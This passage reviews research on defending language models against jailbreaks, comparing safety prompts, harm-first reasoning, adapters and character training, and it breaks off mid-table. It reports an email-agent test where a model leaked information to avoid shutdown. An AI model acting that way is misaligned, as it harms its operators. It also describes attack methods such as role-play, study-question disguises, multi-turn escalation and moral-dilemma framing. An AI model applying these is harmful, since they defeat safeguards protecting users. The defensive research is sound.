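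Other companies' models are less resistant. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) looked for universal jailbreaks, which it defines as attacks that succeed more than 75% of the time in at least one area of misuse. It found many for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Smaller open models can also be vulnerable to simple role-play. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026), putting harmful requests inside role-play scenarios sharply reduced refusals in all four models tested, which had 7 to 14 billion parameters. If the shop's developer chose one of these to save money, old role-play prompts that no longer work on the strongest commercial models might still work on the shop's agent.

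## Experiments with safety instructions and harm-first prompts

Telling a model to avoid harm usually makes known jailbreaks less likely to work, sometimes much less. The protection is much weaker against some ways of disguising a harmful request and against attacks spread over several messages. Many of the experiments also provide little evidence about how many harmless requests the instruction blocks.

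Most of the instructions that researchers have tested follow one of four designs:

- Self-Reminder, from 2023, puts text before and after the user's message asking the model not to produce harmful content.
- Goal Prioritization, also from 2023, tells the model to rank safety above helpfulness when the two conflict.
- Intention Analysis, from 2024, makes the model describe what the user is trying to achieve before it answers.
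- Self-examination makes the model write an answer and then judge whether that answer is harmful.

Suppose a visitor to the shop's website disguises a question about weapons as a question about repairs. With a reminder or a ranking, the model has to detect the danger while it answers. Intention Analysis adds a separate step to detect it. Self-examination checks the answer, where the harmful content may be plainer than in the request, but the shop then has to pay to run the model a second time and hold back each answer until the check is complete.

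### Reminders and rankings

In *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks Through Goal Prioritization*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) argue that jailbreaks work because ordinary training never makes clear whether safety or helpfulness comes first. This is close to what Wei and colleagues call competing objectives. Their prompt tells the model to put safety first and gives two examples, an ordinary question with a helpful answer and a jailbreak with a refusal. In both examples, the model first writes brief "internal thoughts" about whether answering would violate this priority. A developer can hide these thoughts from users.

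They combined 50 jailbreak prompts with 20 harmful questions and compared their prompt with Self-Reminder. A classifier with about 96% accuracy judged the answers.

| Attack success rate | No defence | Self-Reminder | Goal Prioritization |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 66.4% | 28.1% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4 | 48.3% | 7.2% | 3.1% |
| Vicuna 7B | 57.8% | 43.7% | 35.0% |
| Vicuna 13B | 64.5% | 51.6% | 20.8% |
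| Vicuna 33B | 68.2% | 56.3% | 19.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 22.2% | 10.3% | 3.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | 21.0% | 4.8% | 2.5% |

All seven models date from 2023, so these gains were measured on older models. Goal Prioritization had the lowest average attack success rate on every model. The reminder was particularly weak against attacks that asked Vicuna 13B to play several characters at once. These attacks succeeded 95.7% of the time with no defence, 97.1% with the reminder and 47.9% with Goal Prioritization. However, Goal Prioritization also added examples and written thoughts, so this comparison can't show how much of its advantage came from ranking the goals.

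The prompt helped the larger Vicuna models more, cutting the attack success rate by about 40% on the smallest model and about 70% on the largest. Zhang and colleagues think that a model that is better at following instructions is easier both to attack and to defend. Hu and colleagues' results with the Safety Monitor role are consistent with this.

The defence lowered helpfulness scores a little on the strongest models and more on the weaker ones. On AlpacaEval, a set of general questions, ChatGPT's win rate fell from 97% to 96%, while Llama 2 7B's fell from 88% to 74%. On a second set, Vicuna 7B's fell from 72.5% to 50% and ChatGPT's from 96.3% to 87.5%. Self-Reminder lowered Llama 2 7B's AlpacaEval score almost as much, to 75%, and prevented fewer attacks. Because these scores measure general helpfulness, a drop could reflect over-refusal or worse answers, and most of the questions probably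 didn't resemble harmful requests.

An adaptive attack on ChatGPT raised the attack success rate under Goal Prioritization from 3.6% to 7.8%. This is still low, but later attacks succeeded much more often against the same prompt.

### Analysing the request or checking the answer

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeBehavior*, tested the other three designs against five attacks that each use a single message. Averaging their results across the attacks gives these success rates:

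| Average attack success rate | Qwen 2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 57% | 48% |
| Self-Reminder | 24% | 24% |
| Intention Analysis | 6% | 8% |
| Self-examination | 5% | 14% |

The reminder to be responsible, Intention Analysis and self-examination all helped on average, but not against every attack. One attack presents its instructions as a policy file that the model must obey. On Qwen, it succeeded 84% of the time with no defence, 76% with the reminder, 22% with Intention Analysis and never with self-examination. A reminder may do little when the attacker has given the model false rules. On Mistral, an automated attack called Papillon succeeded slightly more often with self-examination (28%) than with no defence (24%).

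The three prompts seemed to have almost no side effects. They wrongly flagged between 0% and 4% of the harmless borderline requests and barely changed Qwen's score on a short general-knowledge test. But the models refused none of those borderline requests without a defence, so the requests may have been too easy to reveal over-refusal.

The same defences did badly against Siege, an attack that runs over several turns and builds on any partial help the model gives. After three rounds, Siege had succeeded on 72% of requests with Self-Reminder, 82% with Intention Analysis and 96% with self-examination. The results table has no undefended rate for Siege, so we can't tell how many successes the prompts prevented. But a defence that holds single-message attacks to an average success rate of 6% can still fail on most requests when the attack is spread over a conversation. Each message and answer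 in a gradual attack may look acceptable by itself.

Zhao and colleagues ran these tests to show the advantages of their own defence, SafeBehavior, which combines two of the designs. It has three stages:

1. The model summarises the intention behind the request and refuses if it is clearly harmful.
2. Otherwise it drafts an answer, lists any harmful content and likely effects, and gives a score from 0 to 1 for how likely it is that the draft results from a jailbreak.
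3. The software returns drafts that score below 0.3 and refuses those above 0.7. The model rewrites anything in between.

Siege succeeded against this defence on 14% of requests. The two stages seem to catch different failures, since the policy-file attack succeeded 20% of the time against the first stage alone, 6% against the second alone and never against both together. The researchers had an interest in their own method doing well, so an independent test with attacks designed to defeat it would be more convincing.

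### Harmful requests in the form of study questions

A more recent attack, called HILL, makes harmful requests resemble a student's questions. In *A Simple and Efficient Learning-Style Prompting for LLM Jailbreaking*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested it with 50 requests from AdvBench. They also changed a few words in each request to make a harmless counterpart, for example one about a bomb-shaped cake. Each defence therefore has a score for the harmful requests, which should be low, and one for the harmless requests, which should be high.

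| Share of requests answered | Attacks, no defence | Attacks, Intention Analysis | Attacks, Goal Prioritization | Harmless, no defence | Harmless, Intention Analysis | Harmless, Goal Prioritization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92% | 38% | 38% | 64% | 42% | 56% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90% | 44% | 68% | 80% | 52% | 70% |
| Claude 4 | 98% | 56% | 20% | 74% | 70% | 56% |
| Gemma 3 | 92% | 98% | 42% | 84% | 94% | 40% |
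| Average of nine models | 91% | 60% | 41% | 75% | 64% | 58% |

Without a defence, the models answered more of the disguised harmful requests than of the harmless ones, apparently because they reacted more to alarming words than to what the user wanted. Goal Prioritization made them better at telling the two apart. On average, it lowered the share of harmful requests they answered by 50 percentage points and the share of harmless ones by 17. The models were still not good at telling them apart, since two in five attacks succeeded and two in five harmless requests went unanswered. Luo and colleagues are nevertheless too harsh on Goal Prioritization when they conclude that the defences are unreliable and do not help the models recognise harmless intent.

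Intention Analysis had less effect, and on Gemma it had none (the apparent rise from 92% to 98% is a difference of only three requests). One transcript suggests why it fails. The model correctly labelled the topic dangerous and wrote that it could not give detailed instructions. But it also described the user's intention as seeking knowledge, which was the attacker's cover story, and began supplying general information before finishing the analysis. The analysis then became part of the prompt for the final answer, where the mistake could help the attacker, as Wolf and colleagues' mixture model predicts.

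The percentages depend on a list of 37 refusal phrases. For most of these phrases, the software searched only the first 150 characters of the answer. This could put Goal Prioritization at a disadvantage, because it makes the model write its thoughts first, so a refusal might come too late to be counted. A check with GPT-5 as judge gave similar success rates for five models, but it covered only the attacks without defences. In the harmless scores, a helpful answer that called something "illegal" near the beginning would count as a refusal.

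A study question needs no fictional villain or elaborate story, which is important for the shop's agent. A customer who asks how a lock mechanism works may be a burglar or just have a broken lock, and the text may not contain enough information for any analysis of intent to tell which.

### A safe assistant or a safe task

In *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of framing the same safety instruction, as a role and as a task. The role prompt described a safe, helpful and harmless assistant that puts users' safety first and refuses harmful requests. The task prompt gave the model the job of providing helpful, accurate and safe answers and told it to refuse anything that could cause harm.

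The experiments used six fixed jailbreaks, including role-play, poems and instructions that suppress refusals, on the 520 AdvBench requests. The table shows the share of answers that a classifier rated safe, so higher is better.

| Safe answers under attack | No defence | Role prompt | Task prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 75.6% | 98.8% | 93.1% |
| Qwen 3 8B, thinking mode | 52.0% | 90.8% | 77.4% |
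| Llama 2 7B | 86.5% | 95.5% | 92.7% |
| Pangu 7B | 84.3% | 94.9% | 96.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.0% | 94.6% | 96.5% |

Both prompts helped every model, the role prompt more on three models and the task prompt more on two. Both tell the model to refuse harmful requests, so, as with the Safety Monitor role, the gains are evidence for safety instructions rather than ordinary roles. Safety instructions can also help much less against an attack that has already displaced the model's usual character. In the tests of evolved personas, an instruction to put safety first restored only a small part of the lost refusals.

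Wang and colleagues do not report how many harmless requests each prompt blocked. They used XSTest, a set of requests meant to reveal over-refusal, and found refusal rates from 34.5% to 83.4%. But they had also added jailbreaks to these requests, so the models may have been refusing the jailbreak rather than the question.

The paper's main experiment added three sample exchanges after each prompt. One version used harmless questions, such as one about the capital of France, with ordinary answers, and the other used harmful questions with refusals. The main finding reported is that examples strengthen the role prompt and weaken the task prompt. The largest reported gain for the role prompt is 4.5 percentage points, although the introduction and conclusion give 4.3. The largest loss for the task prompt was on Qwen 7B, where adding the harmless examples reduced the share of safe answers by 21.2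 points, from 96.5% to 75.3%.

| Change in safe answers, in points | Role, harmless examples | Role, refusals | Task, harmless examples | Task, refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | +1.0 | −1.9 | +4.7 | −10.7 |
| Qwen 3 8B, thinking mode | −5.0 | −13.2 | −4.9 | −15.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | −0.4 | +2.2 | −9.7 | +0.1 |
| Pangu 7B | +4.3 | +3.9 | −1.9 | −3.4 |
| Qwen 7B | +0.6 | +4.5 | −21.2 | −13.6 |

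Adding examples made the task prompt less effective on most of these models, but it is doubtful that it made the role prompt more effective. The largest improvement in the table, 4.7 points, was for a task prompt. The paper's averages also exclude the thinking model for the role prompt but include it for the task prompt. With all five models included, the role prompt's average change was +0.1 points with harmless examples and −0.9 with refusals, compared with −6.6 and −8.7 for the task prompt. Across all four of the paper's test sets, the role prompt's average change was slightly negative with both kinds of example. A safer conclusion is that examples can badly weaken a task prompt but make little difference, on average, to a role prompt.

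Wang and colleagues offer two mathematical explanations. For the role prompt, they treat each safe example as evidence that the model should behave like a safe assistant, which raises the probability of safe answers. For the task prompt, they argue that the examples compete for the model's attention. If the instruction has length L₀ and the examples have length L_F, the instruction's share of attention falls roughly in proportion to

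L₀ / (L₀ + L_F)

But both arguments apply equally to both prompts. Safe examples are also evidence that the model should carry out a task safely, and extra text also competes with a description of a role. The paper claims that the role prompt benefits from coming first, while the examples push the task prompt towards the middle. But in its formal set-up, the system prompt comes before the examples in both cases. The "theorems" therefore predict opposite effects only if we assume that a different mechanism dominates for each prompt, which is what they were meant to explain.

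The dilution formula also can't explain the task prompt's 4.7-point gain, and it doesn't explain why Llama lost 9.7 points with harmless examples but none with refusals. Wang and colleagues never measured attention, and they describe the mechanisms as hypotheses in their list of limitations. If the shop's developer adds sample conversations to teach the agent a friendly tone, the developer has good reason to repeat the safety tests afterwards.

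### Naming the likely attack

A warning can be more specific if software first identifies how the attacker has disguised the request. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CARES*, tried this with medical requests. Their dataset has about 18,000 prompts at four levels of harm, from harmless to severe. Some are direct, and others use vague or indirect wording, substituted words or role-play. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to recognise the type of disguise, which it did with 97.7% accuracy in validation, and used its classification to add a reminder to the prompt.

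Chen and colleagues report large improvements for Claude 3.5 Haiku and two small Llama models, and marginal ones for GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek V3. They suggest that such warnings may help most when a model's own safety is weak. Their scores before the warning don't support this:

| Model | Safety Score before the warning | Reported improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.64 | Large |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.58 | Large |
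| DeepSeek V3 | 0.57 | Marginal |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.56 | Large |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.56 | Marginal |

Claude started with the highest score of the five models and still gained a lot, while GPT-4o mini started tied for the lowest and hardly improved. Their gains may depend more on how each model responds to a warning than on how safe it was before.

The Safety Score also makes over-refusal hard to see. It gives full marks for refusing any harmful request and for answering any harmless one. But only one of the four levels is harmless, and the researchers generated equal numbers of prompts at each level before removing duplicates. If the proportions stayed about equal, a model that refused everything would score about 0.75, higher than the 0.71 of the best model they tested. A warning could therefore raise the score just by making a model refuse more often. That risk is serious in medicine, and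 the disguises had already made the models more likely to reject harmless questions.

The researchers trained the classifier on half of the prompts and tested it on the other half, which used the same three disguises. A prompt with a different disguise might get no warning, or the wrong one. This approach also requires a developer to train and run a second model, so it involves more than changing the prompt.

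### When thinking about harm backfires

Most harm-first procedures are based on the assumption that a model will behave more safely if it thinks before answering. Tests of models with a built-in thinking mode, which write out their reasoning before they reply, provide some evidence against this. When Wang and colleagues tested models without a defence, turning on thinking lowered the share of safe answers under attack from 75.6% to 52.0% on Qwen 3 and from 84.3% to 42.1% on Pangu. On open requests, the share changed little on Qwen, from 99.0% to 97.3%, but fell from 99.8% to 75.0% on Pangu.

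Part of Pangu's fall may come from the scoring. In its thinking mode, 86.2% of the answers to open requests counted as refusals but only 75.0% counted as safe, so at least 11.2% counted as both refusals and unsafe. Perhaps the classifier marked these answers unsafe because of harmful material in the reasoning before the refusal. That would matter much less if the developer hid the reasoning from users.

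The thinking models weren't thinking specifically about harm. With the role prompt, Qwen's thinking mode gave safe answers 90.8% of the time under attack, up 38.8 points, the largest gain in the experiment. It was still less safe than the ordinary mode with the same prompt, but the gap shrank from 23.6 points to 8. Goal Prioritization also makes a model write down its thoughts, and it made attacks succeed less often on every model in the original tests. So deliberation doesn't necessarily make a model less safe.

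A more direct danger is that attackers can frame the moral choice themselves. *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* (Chua, Thai and colleagues, 2025) presents TRIAL, a multi-turn attack that turns a harmful request into a moral dilemma in which refusing appears to cause the greater harm. The attack uses the model's own moral judgement as a reason for it to help. With dilemmas about producing the best overall outcome, success rates ranged from 14% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 87% on GLM-4-Plus, with 46% on GPT-4o and 70% on Llama 3.1 8B. Dilemmas based on duty, virtue or care worked about as well on the three models tested with all four kinds.

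On four of the eight models, TRIAL was the most successful of nine attacks. Another multi-turn attack succeeded on 37% of requests to Claude, so the dilemma was not Claude's main weakness. The results also don't separate the effect of moral reasoning from that of an attacking model continually adapting the conversation.

Chua and colleagues tested whether asking a model to reason step by step would help. The instruction was general and did not tell the model to consider harm first.

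| | Llama 3.1 8B | With step-by-step prompt | Mistral 7B | With step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRIAL succeeded | 66% | 73% | 44% | 36% |
| PAP succeeded | 20% | 21% | 41% | 48% |
| DRA succeeded | 23% | 17% | 50% | 50% |
| Refusals on XSTest | 7% | 9% | 1% | 5% |
| Refusals on PHTest | 3% | 4% | 0% | 2% |
| Refusals on FalseReject | 42% | 37% | 11% | 9% |

DRA disguises the request, and the last three rows measure over-refusal. Reasoning made TRIAL more successful on Llama and less successful on Mistral, while the persuasion attack PAP became more successful on Mistral. Over-refusal also rose in some cases and fell in others. Unguided reasoning therefore does not seem to be a dependable defence. *Strong but Brittle* likewise found failures even in models that reason about safety first.

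The wording of a harm-first instruction may therefore matter a great deal. "Choose whichever response causes less harm" tells the model to make the comparison that a dilemma is designed to distort. "Refuse if the answer itself would be harmful, whatever the reason given" should give the attacker's story less influence on the model's decision. None of these studies compared the two wordings under TRIAL, so the advantage of the stricter one is an inference. The stricter wording could also make a model refuse people with honest reasons for asking, such as a doctor choosing between two risky treatments.

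## Direct comparisons of prompting with training

A good prompt can do about as well as extra training against openly harmful requests and some fixed jailbreaks. In the few experiments that compare the two directly, training protected better against attackers who adapt to the model's replies. But these experiments used small models, and the trained defence with the most detailed results also made the model much worse at programming.

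### A prompted model close to a safety-trained one

The result most favourable to prompting comes from a student experiment for a Harvard course on AI safety. The student compared two models with 8 billion parameters, both made by training a smaller model to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. One had little safety training, and the other, RealSafe-R1, had been trained further to refuse harmful requests. The student ran each with no system prompt and with every combination of three texts: a few sentences asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, a list of eight principles, and thirty lines of rules. The principles included "Harmlessness first", an instruction to put safety before helpfulness when the two conflict.

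All the prompts made the first model refuse many more harmful requests. With suitable prompts, its refusal rate on these requests came within 5% of RealSafe-R1's. It also refused fewer harmless requests than RealSafe-R1, about half as many on a difficult set and a fifth to a tenth as many on an easier set.

RealSafe-R1 was easy to beat on over-refusal because it refused 98% to 100% of the difficult harmless requests. One of the two models was also built on Qwen 3 and the other on Llama 3.1, so the safety training may not explain the whole difference between them. The student repeated each test only three times, and the over-refusal rates varied too much between runs for a significance test to be worthwhile.

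More importantly, the experiment included no jailbreaks, so it shows only that a prompt can make a model refuse openly harmful requests, which is the easier task. The student also tried the prompts on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and they made the models refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. On the difficult set, the principles caused the least over-refusal for GPT-4o and Claude, while the rules caused the least for Gemini, so the best style for one model may not be the best for another.

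### How a constitutional adapter works

Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional Adapters*, made a fairer comparison by adding either a prompt or a small amount of training to the same model. Their main tests used Qwen 3.5 4B, a 4-billion-parameter model that its developer had already trained, so they compared how much protection each addition gave beyond that training.

They produced the training text in four steps:

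1. Claude Opus 5 extracted principles from Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out the values it wants Claude to have.
2. It invented situations that would put each principle under pressure.
3. It wrote a conversation or a story for each one, in which an AI behaves as the constitution asks. In a typical conversation, a user has a reasonable goal but could reach it faster by breaking a rule.
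4. It scored the results, and software removed the weak ones and any that mentioned Claude or Anthropic.

This gave about 18,000 documents, or 45 million tokens. None of them contained a jailbreak or a harmful request.

The next stage was to train an adapter, a small set of extra numbers that modifies the model's weights without replacing them. The usual method, called low-rank adaptation or LoRA, leaves a matrix of weights W as it is and adds the product of two narrow matrices, B and A. In this model, one of the matrices holds about 10.5 million numbers, while its B and A together hold 26,624. The model then uses

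W + αBA

where α sets the strength of the change. At α = 0 the original model returns.

Training on any large set of artificial documents also changes a model's style and habits, which can weaken its refusals. To remove that side effect, Lowet and Kurzeja trained a second, control adapter on documents about careful work in subjects such as gardening and home repair. The same model wrote these by almost the same process, but from a handbook with no ethical content. If C is the change learned from the constitution documents and K the change learned from the control documents, the finished defence is

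W + α(C − K)

The subtraction should cancel what the two sets have in common, such as their format and tone, and leave the effect of the constitution. It reduced the success rate of ActorAttack, a multi-turn attack, from 77% of requests with the constitution adapter alone to 59%.

Lowet and Kurzeja tested whether the control adapter had simply learned to comply with everything, in which case subtracting it would make any model refuse more. They applied it in reverse, with no constitution adapter, but this too weakened the defences.

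### Results under attack

The prompts were reasonable ones to compare with training. The safety prompt described a safe and responsible assistant and instructed it to refuse help with violence, weapons, fraud and other harms, but to help fully with legitimate requests. The constitution prompt was a shortened, roughly 4,900-word version of Claude's constitution. Lowet and Kurzeja tried 20 prompts of each kind and found no large differences, so the results are unlikely to depend on one badly worded instruction.

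Claude Haiku 4.5 scored how specific and convincing each answer was, and an attack counted as successful only if the score was above a threshold. The adapter column shows the average for three separately trained versions.

| Attack success rate, Qwen 3.5 4B | No defence | Safety prompt | Constitution prompt | Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense | 35.2% | 11.5% | 24.4% | 12.8% |
| CodeAttack | 24.7% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 0.5% |
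| ReNeLLM | 23.6% | 3.7% | 5.6% | 1.5% |
| Pliny templates | 56.0% | 35.5% | 12.8% | 0.9% |
| Best-of-N, 75 tries | 76.1% | 15.6% | 31.6% | 13.0% |
| PAIR | 44.3% | 26.2% | 18.9% | 3.1% |
| ActorAttack | 95.0% | 90.1% | 91.7% | 58.8% |
| Crescendo | 99.2% | 96.0% | 98.6% | 75.3% |

The first four attacks are static. Three disguise a request as a question about the past, a programming task or routine writing, and the fourth uses the Pliny templates, which are fixed prompts that try to reverse the model's refusal. The safety prompt did about as well as the adapter against the three disguises. Against the Pliny templates, the adapter did far better than the safety prompt, and the constitution prompt came in between.

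The safety prompt also nearly matched the adapter against best-of-N, but it did much worse against PAIR, which used only 15 tries per request. So a prompt can withstand many random tries and still fail against fewer tries that build on the model's earlier answers.

The prompts were nearly useless against the multi-turn attacks. Crescendo starts with an innocent topic and moves towards the harmful one, going back a step whenever the model refuses. It succeeded on 96.0% of requests when the model had the safety prompt. The adapter helped much more, but Crescendo still succeeded on three-quarters of requests and ActorAttack on well over half, so a product that relied on the adapter alone would still be unsafe.

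Lowet and Kurzeja also tested a basic form of steering, which adds a fixed pattern linked to refusal to the model's activations. It did as well as the adapter against PAIR, which succeeded 3.7% of the time, but Crescendo succeeded 90.9% of the time and ActorAttack 88.1%. The adapter's advantage therefore did not come simply from changing the model internally. The constitution documents apparently taught the model something more useful in a long conversation than a general push towards refusing.

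A second kind of defence, trained on the same documents, was a steering vector whose strength varies with the model's internal state. Its results depended heavily on the training run. One of the three versions reduced PAIR's success by only 6 points, while the other two reduced it by 40 or more. A developer who trained it once would need to test it to find out whether it was a good defence.

### Long texts and an agent with email

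To test whether a system prompt still protects a model when an attack comes long after it, Lowet and Kurzeja put up to 65,536 tokens of a 1908 book about horses between the prompt and the Pliny attack. The prompts protected the model less as the text grew longer, and eventually the attack succeeded more often with a prompt than without one. The adapter kept protecting the model at every length. Lowet and Kurzeja suggest that the model attends less to a distant prompt, whereas the adapter acts on every token.

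This is a realistic problem for the shop's agent, which might read a long repair manual before a customer's question. The developer could repeat the safety instruction after the manual, as Self-Reminder does after a user's message, but the experiment didn't test that. It also used only the Pliny templates, because the other attacks' success changed too much with the added text even when the model had no defence.

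In another test, the model played an email agent at a fictional company. Nobody asked it to do anything harmful, but it could leak embarrassing information to help it reach its goal or avoid being shut down. With no defence, it leaked in 39.3% of trials. The safety prompt did not reduce the rate (41.0%), while the constitution prompt cut it to 20.6% and the adapter to 2.8%.

The safety prompt probably failed here because it was about refusing harmful requests, and these scenarios contained none. The constitution prompt also covers honesty and accepting human oversight. A harm-first instruction for an agent therefore needs to cover the agent's own actions as well as users' requests.

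An agent can also leak less because it has become worse at using tools, since a leak counts only if the model sends the email. This could explain part of the result for the steering vectors. The control vectors, which had learned nothing about ethics, reduced leaking by 19 to 28 points and lowered accuracy in a tool-use test by 33 points. It is a less likely explanation for the adapters, because the control adapters lost 4 to 13 points in tool use but leaked as often as the original model.

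### What the protection cost

The adapter made the model refuse more harmless requests and do worse at some ordinary tasks. The prompts cost much less.

| Qwen 3.5 4B | No defence | Safety prompt | Constitution prompt | Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests refused (XSTest) | 5.0% | 10.3% | 13.0% | 24.3% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 73.8% | 73.9% | 72.1% | 69.6% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 96.2% | 96.3% | 96.2% | 94.0% |
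| Programming tasks passed (BigCodeBench) | 45.8% | 44.4% | 44.9% | 25.0% |
| Correct tool calls (BFCL) | 78.3% | 76.9% | 71.6% | 64.0% |

Lowet and Kurzeja call the loss of capability moderate, which is fair for the knowledge and mathematics scores. But with the adapter, the model failed almost half of the programming tasks that the original model had passed. The trained steering vectors lowered the programming score by only about 8 points, though they were less reliable under attack.

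Over-refusal varied widely between training runs, from about 12% to 40% of the XSTest requests. The version that refused the most harmless requests also resisted multi-turn attacks best, which suggests that some of the protection came from refusing more of everything. Over-refusal can't explain all of the protection, because the version that refused 12% of harmless requests, close to the safety prompt's 10%, held ActorAttack's success rate to 66.5%, compared with 90.1% for the safety prompt.

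A company that controls how the model runs can change α at any time. It could keep α low for most customers and raise it when a monitoring system flags a conversation, which would avoid some of the over-refusal. Neither a system prompt nor ordinary training has a setting like this. The shop's developer could use the method only by running an open model or finding a provider that offers it, so in practice many developers can still choose only between prompts.

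The results on three other models, with up to 8 billion parameters, generally agreed but were smaller and less consistent. Larger models may follow prompts better and may also respond differently to an adapter. Lowet and Kurzeja didn't compare the adapter with training all of a model's weights on the same documents. They also didn't test attacks designed specifically to defeat the adapter, which are the hardest kind of adaptive attack.

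### Keeping a character

Training also does better than prompting at keeping a model in character when a user tells it to stop. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, gave three small open models eleven characters, including a sarcastic one, a loving one and one that hides bad advice behind a helpful manner. For each character they wrote about ten first-person statements, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease".

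Training began with a larger model answering a set of questions in character, with the character's statements in its system prompt. The small model answered the same questions without the statements. Preference training then made the small model more likely to give the larger model's answers and less likely to give its own, which moved the effect of the prompt into its weights. The small model next wrote 10,000 descriptions of itself and 2,000 conversations with itself, and was trained on those too.

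Maiya and colleagues then ran 500 questions with eight instructions to drop any role-play and answer naturally, and used a classifier to judge which character each answer fitted. The system prompts were "particularly brittle", and the models often went back to sounding like a generic assistant. Steering worked well on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B but poorly on Qwen 2.5 7B. The trained characters held up best on average.

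A second test put an ordinary answer from the original model into the conversation and asked the trained model to continue. A score of 1 would mean the classifier recognised every character.

| Score for staying in character | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage of training only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Both stages | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

The self-descriptions clearly helped. This test compared two amounts of training and had no prompted version, so it can't show how well a prompt would have worked.

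Neither test measured whether the models refused harmful requests. The same method made both the loving character and the deceptive one hard to dislodge. Berczi and colleagues found with prompted characters that a model's voice can be a poor guide to what it will refuse. Training a character into the shop's agent would make the character harder for a visitor to remove, but the developer would still have to check separately what the agent refuses.

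### Refusals that ignore the role

*Disentangling Intent from Role* trains a model to refuse harmful requests whatever character it is playing, though the character may still change how its answers sound. During training, an opponent keeps producing new characters to try to break the model's refusals.

The opponent works much like the persona search by Zhang and colleagues and starts from the same 35 characters. It also keeps a family tree of the characters and, when one succeeds, gives its ancestors some of the credit, so the search returns to families that have produced good attacks.

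The defence compares the model with itself. If q is a harmful request and p is a character, the training penalises the difference between the model's answers to q alone and its answers to q with p added:

KL( answers to q ‖ answers to p and q )

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions match. As a simplified example, suppose the model refuses a request 99% of the time without a character and 10% of the time with one. The penalty is then about 2.2. If training raises the second figure to 95%, the penalty falls to about 0.02. The answers without a character stay fixed during this step because otherwise the model could reduce the penalty by becoming less safe in both cases.

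This penalty only makes the two sets of answers agree, so if the model helped with the plain request, it would also learn to help in character. The full method therefore adds preference training on pairs of safe and harmful answers, and ordinary training on harmless requests to limit over-refusal.

*Disentangling Intent from Role* reports that the method significantly reduced the success of persona attacks on Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B while preserving the models' general ability. The training directly addresses the weakness that role-play attacks exploit. But if it worked perfectly, a developer's role prompt would no longer affect refusals. That would prevent accidents like the one where a data analyst role made a model far easier to jailbreak, but it would also remove the benefit of a role such as the Safety Monitor.

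*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) applies the same principle to jailbreaks in general. It pairs 100 harmful requests with versions rewritten by PAIR and trains the model to refuse each rewritten version as it would the plain request. The test uses 100 different requests in the same format, so a good result would show that the training carries over to new requests, but not that it carries over to a different kind of attack.

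### Training a model to obey its prompt

A company can also use training to make prompts work better. To show how much room there was for improvement, Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) first added between 1 and 20 simple rules to the system prompt of a real text-adventure game. Each rule told the model to output certain text under a certain condition. GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and three other models followed a few rules fairly well, but their pass rates fell towards zero as the number of rules grew. The conversations were short, and no user was trying to make the models break the rules.

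Real system prompts often contain several rules. Those that Mu and colleagues collected from two public libraries averaged 5.1 rules each. A developer who adds a rule for every danger they can think of may therefore end up with a model that follows fewer of them.

To make models obey their system prompts more reliably, Mu and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet find the rules in 1,850 real system prompts and write user messages that either fitted or conflicted with them. One prompt made the model a duck in Baltimore's harbour that could answer only with quacks and actions, and a conflicting message ordered it to speak English. Training on realistic examples like these improved results considerably, but Mu and colleagues still conclude that "current techniques fall short" of reliable obedience. The models they tested are now well over a year old.

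This kind of training makes a model follow whatever the system prompt contains. That helps the shop's agent, because visitors can't write its system prompt. But the training doesn't protect against someone who pays for direct access and puts a malicious role in the system prompt, and it might make that attack easier, so a model also needs refusals that no prompt can switch off.

### When training fails

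None of these experiments uses a leading commercial model to compare prompting with training. In the red-team study of Claude models, fixed attacks almost never worked and adaptive ones occasionally did. But without a less thoroughly trained version of the same models for comparison, it's hard to tell how much of the models' resistance came from safety training.

Adaptive attacks are a problem for trained defences too. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) argues that stronger adaptive attacks can get past defences that did well in earlier tests, both against jailbreaks and against instructions hidden in material that an agent reads. The adapter's results are consistent with this, since fixed attacks succeeded least often against it and attacks that developed over a conversation succeeded most often.

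Even training that starts very early can leave refusals fragile. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* tested models that were taught an assistant's values from the first stage of training. Changing how the software marked the assistant's turn, or editing the model directly to remove its ability to refuse, broke refusals under every training method compared. Refusals dropped most in the models with early training. Those models' scores on tests of values held up much better, so a model can keep expressing good values after its refusals have failed. Someone running an open model could make either change, but a visitor to the shop's website could not.

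Training for an unrelated purpose can also make a model easier to jailbreak. In Lowet and Kurzeja's experiment, control adapters trained on harmless documents about careful work raised PAIR's success rate from 44% to nearly 100%. A developer might weaken the shop's agent in a similar way by training it on friendly conversations.

In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) trained four small models on EmpatheticDialogues, a public set of sympathetic conversations, and then sent each model 300 harmful instructions. In a second experiment, they trained the models on ordinary conversations in which GPT-4o had rewritten the assistant's replies to sound like a close friend.

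| Harmful instructions not refused | Qwen 2.5 7B | Mistral 7B | SmolLM3 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
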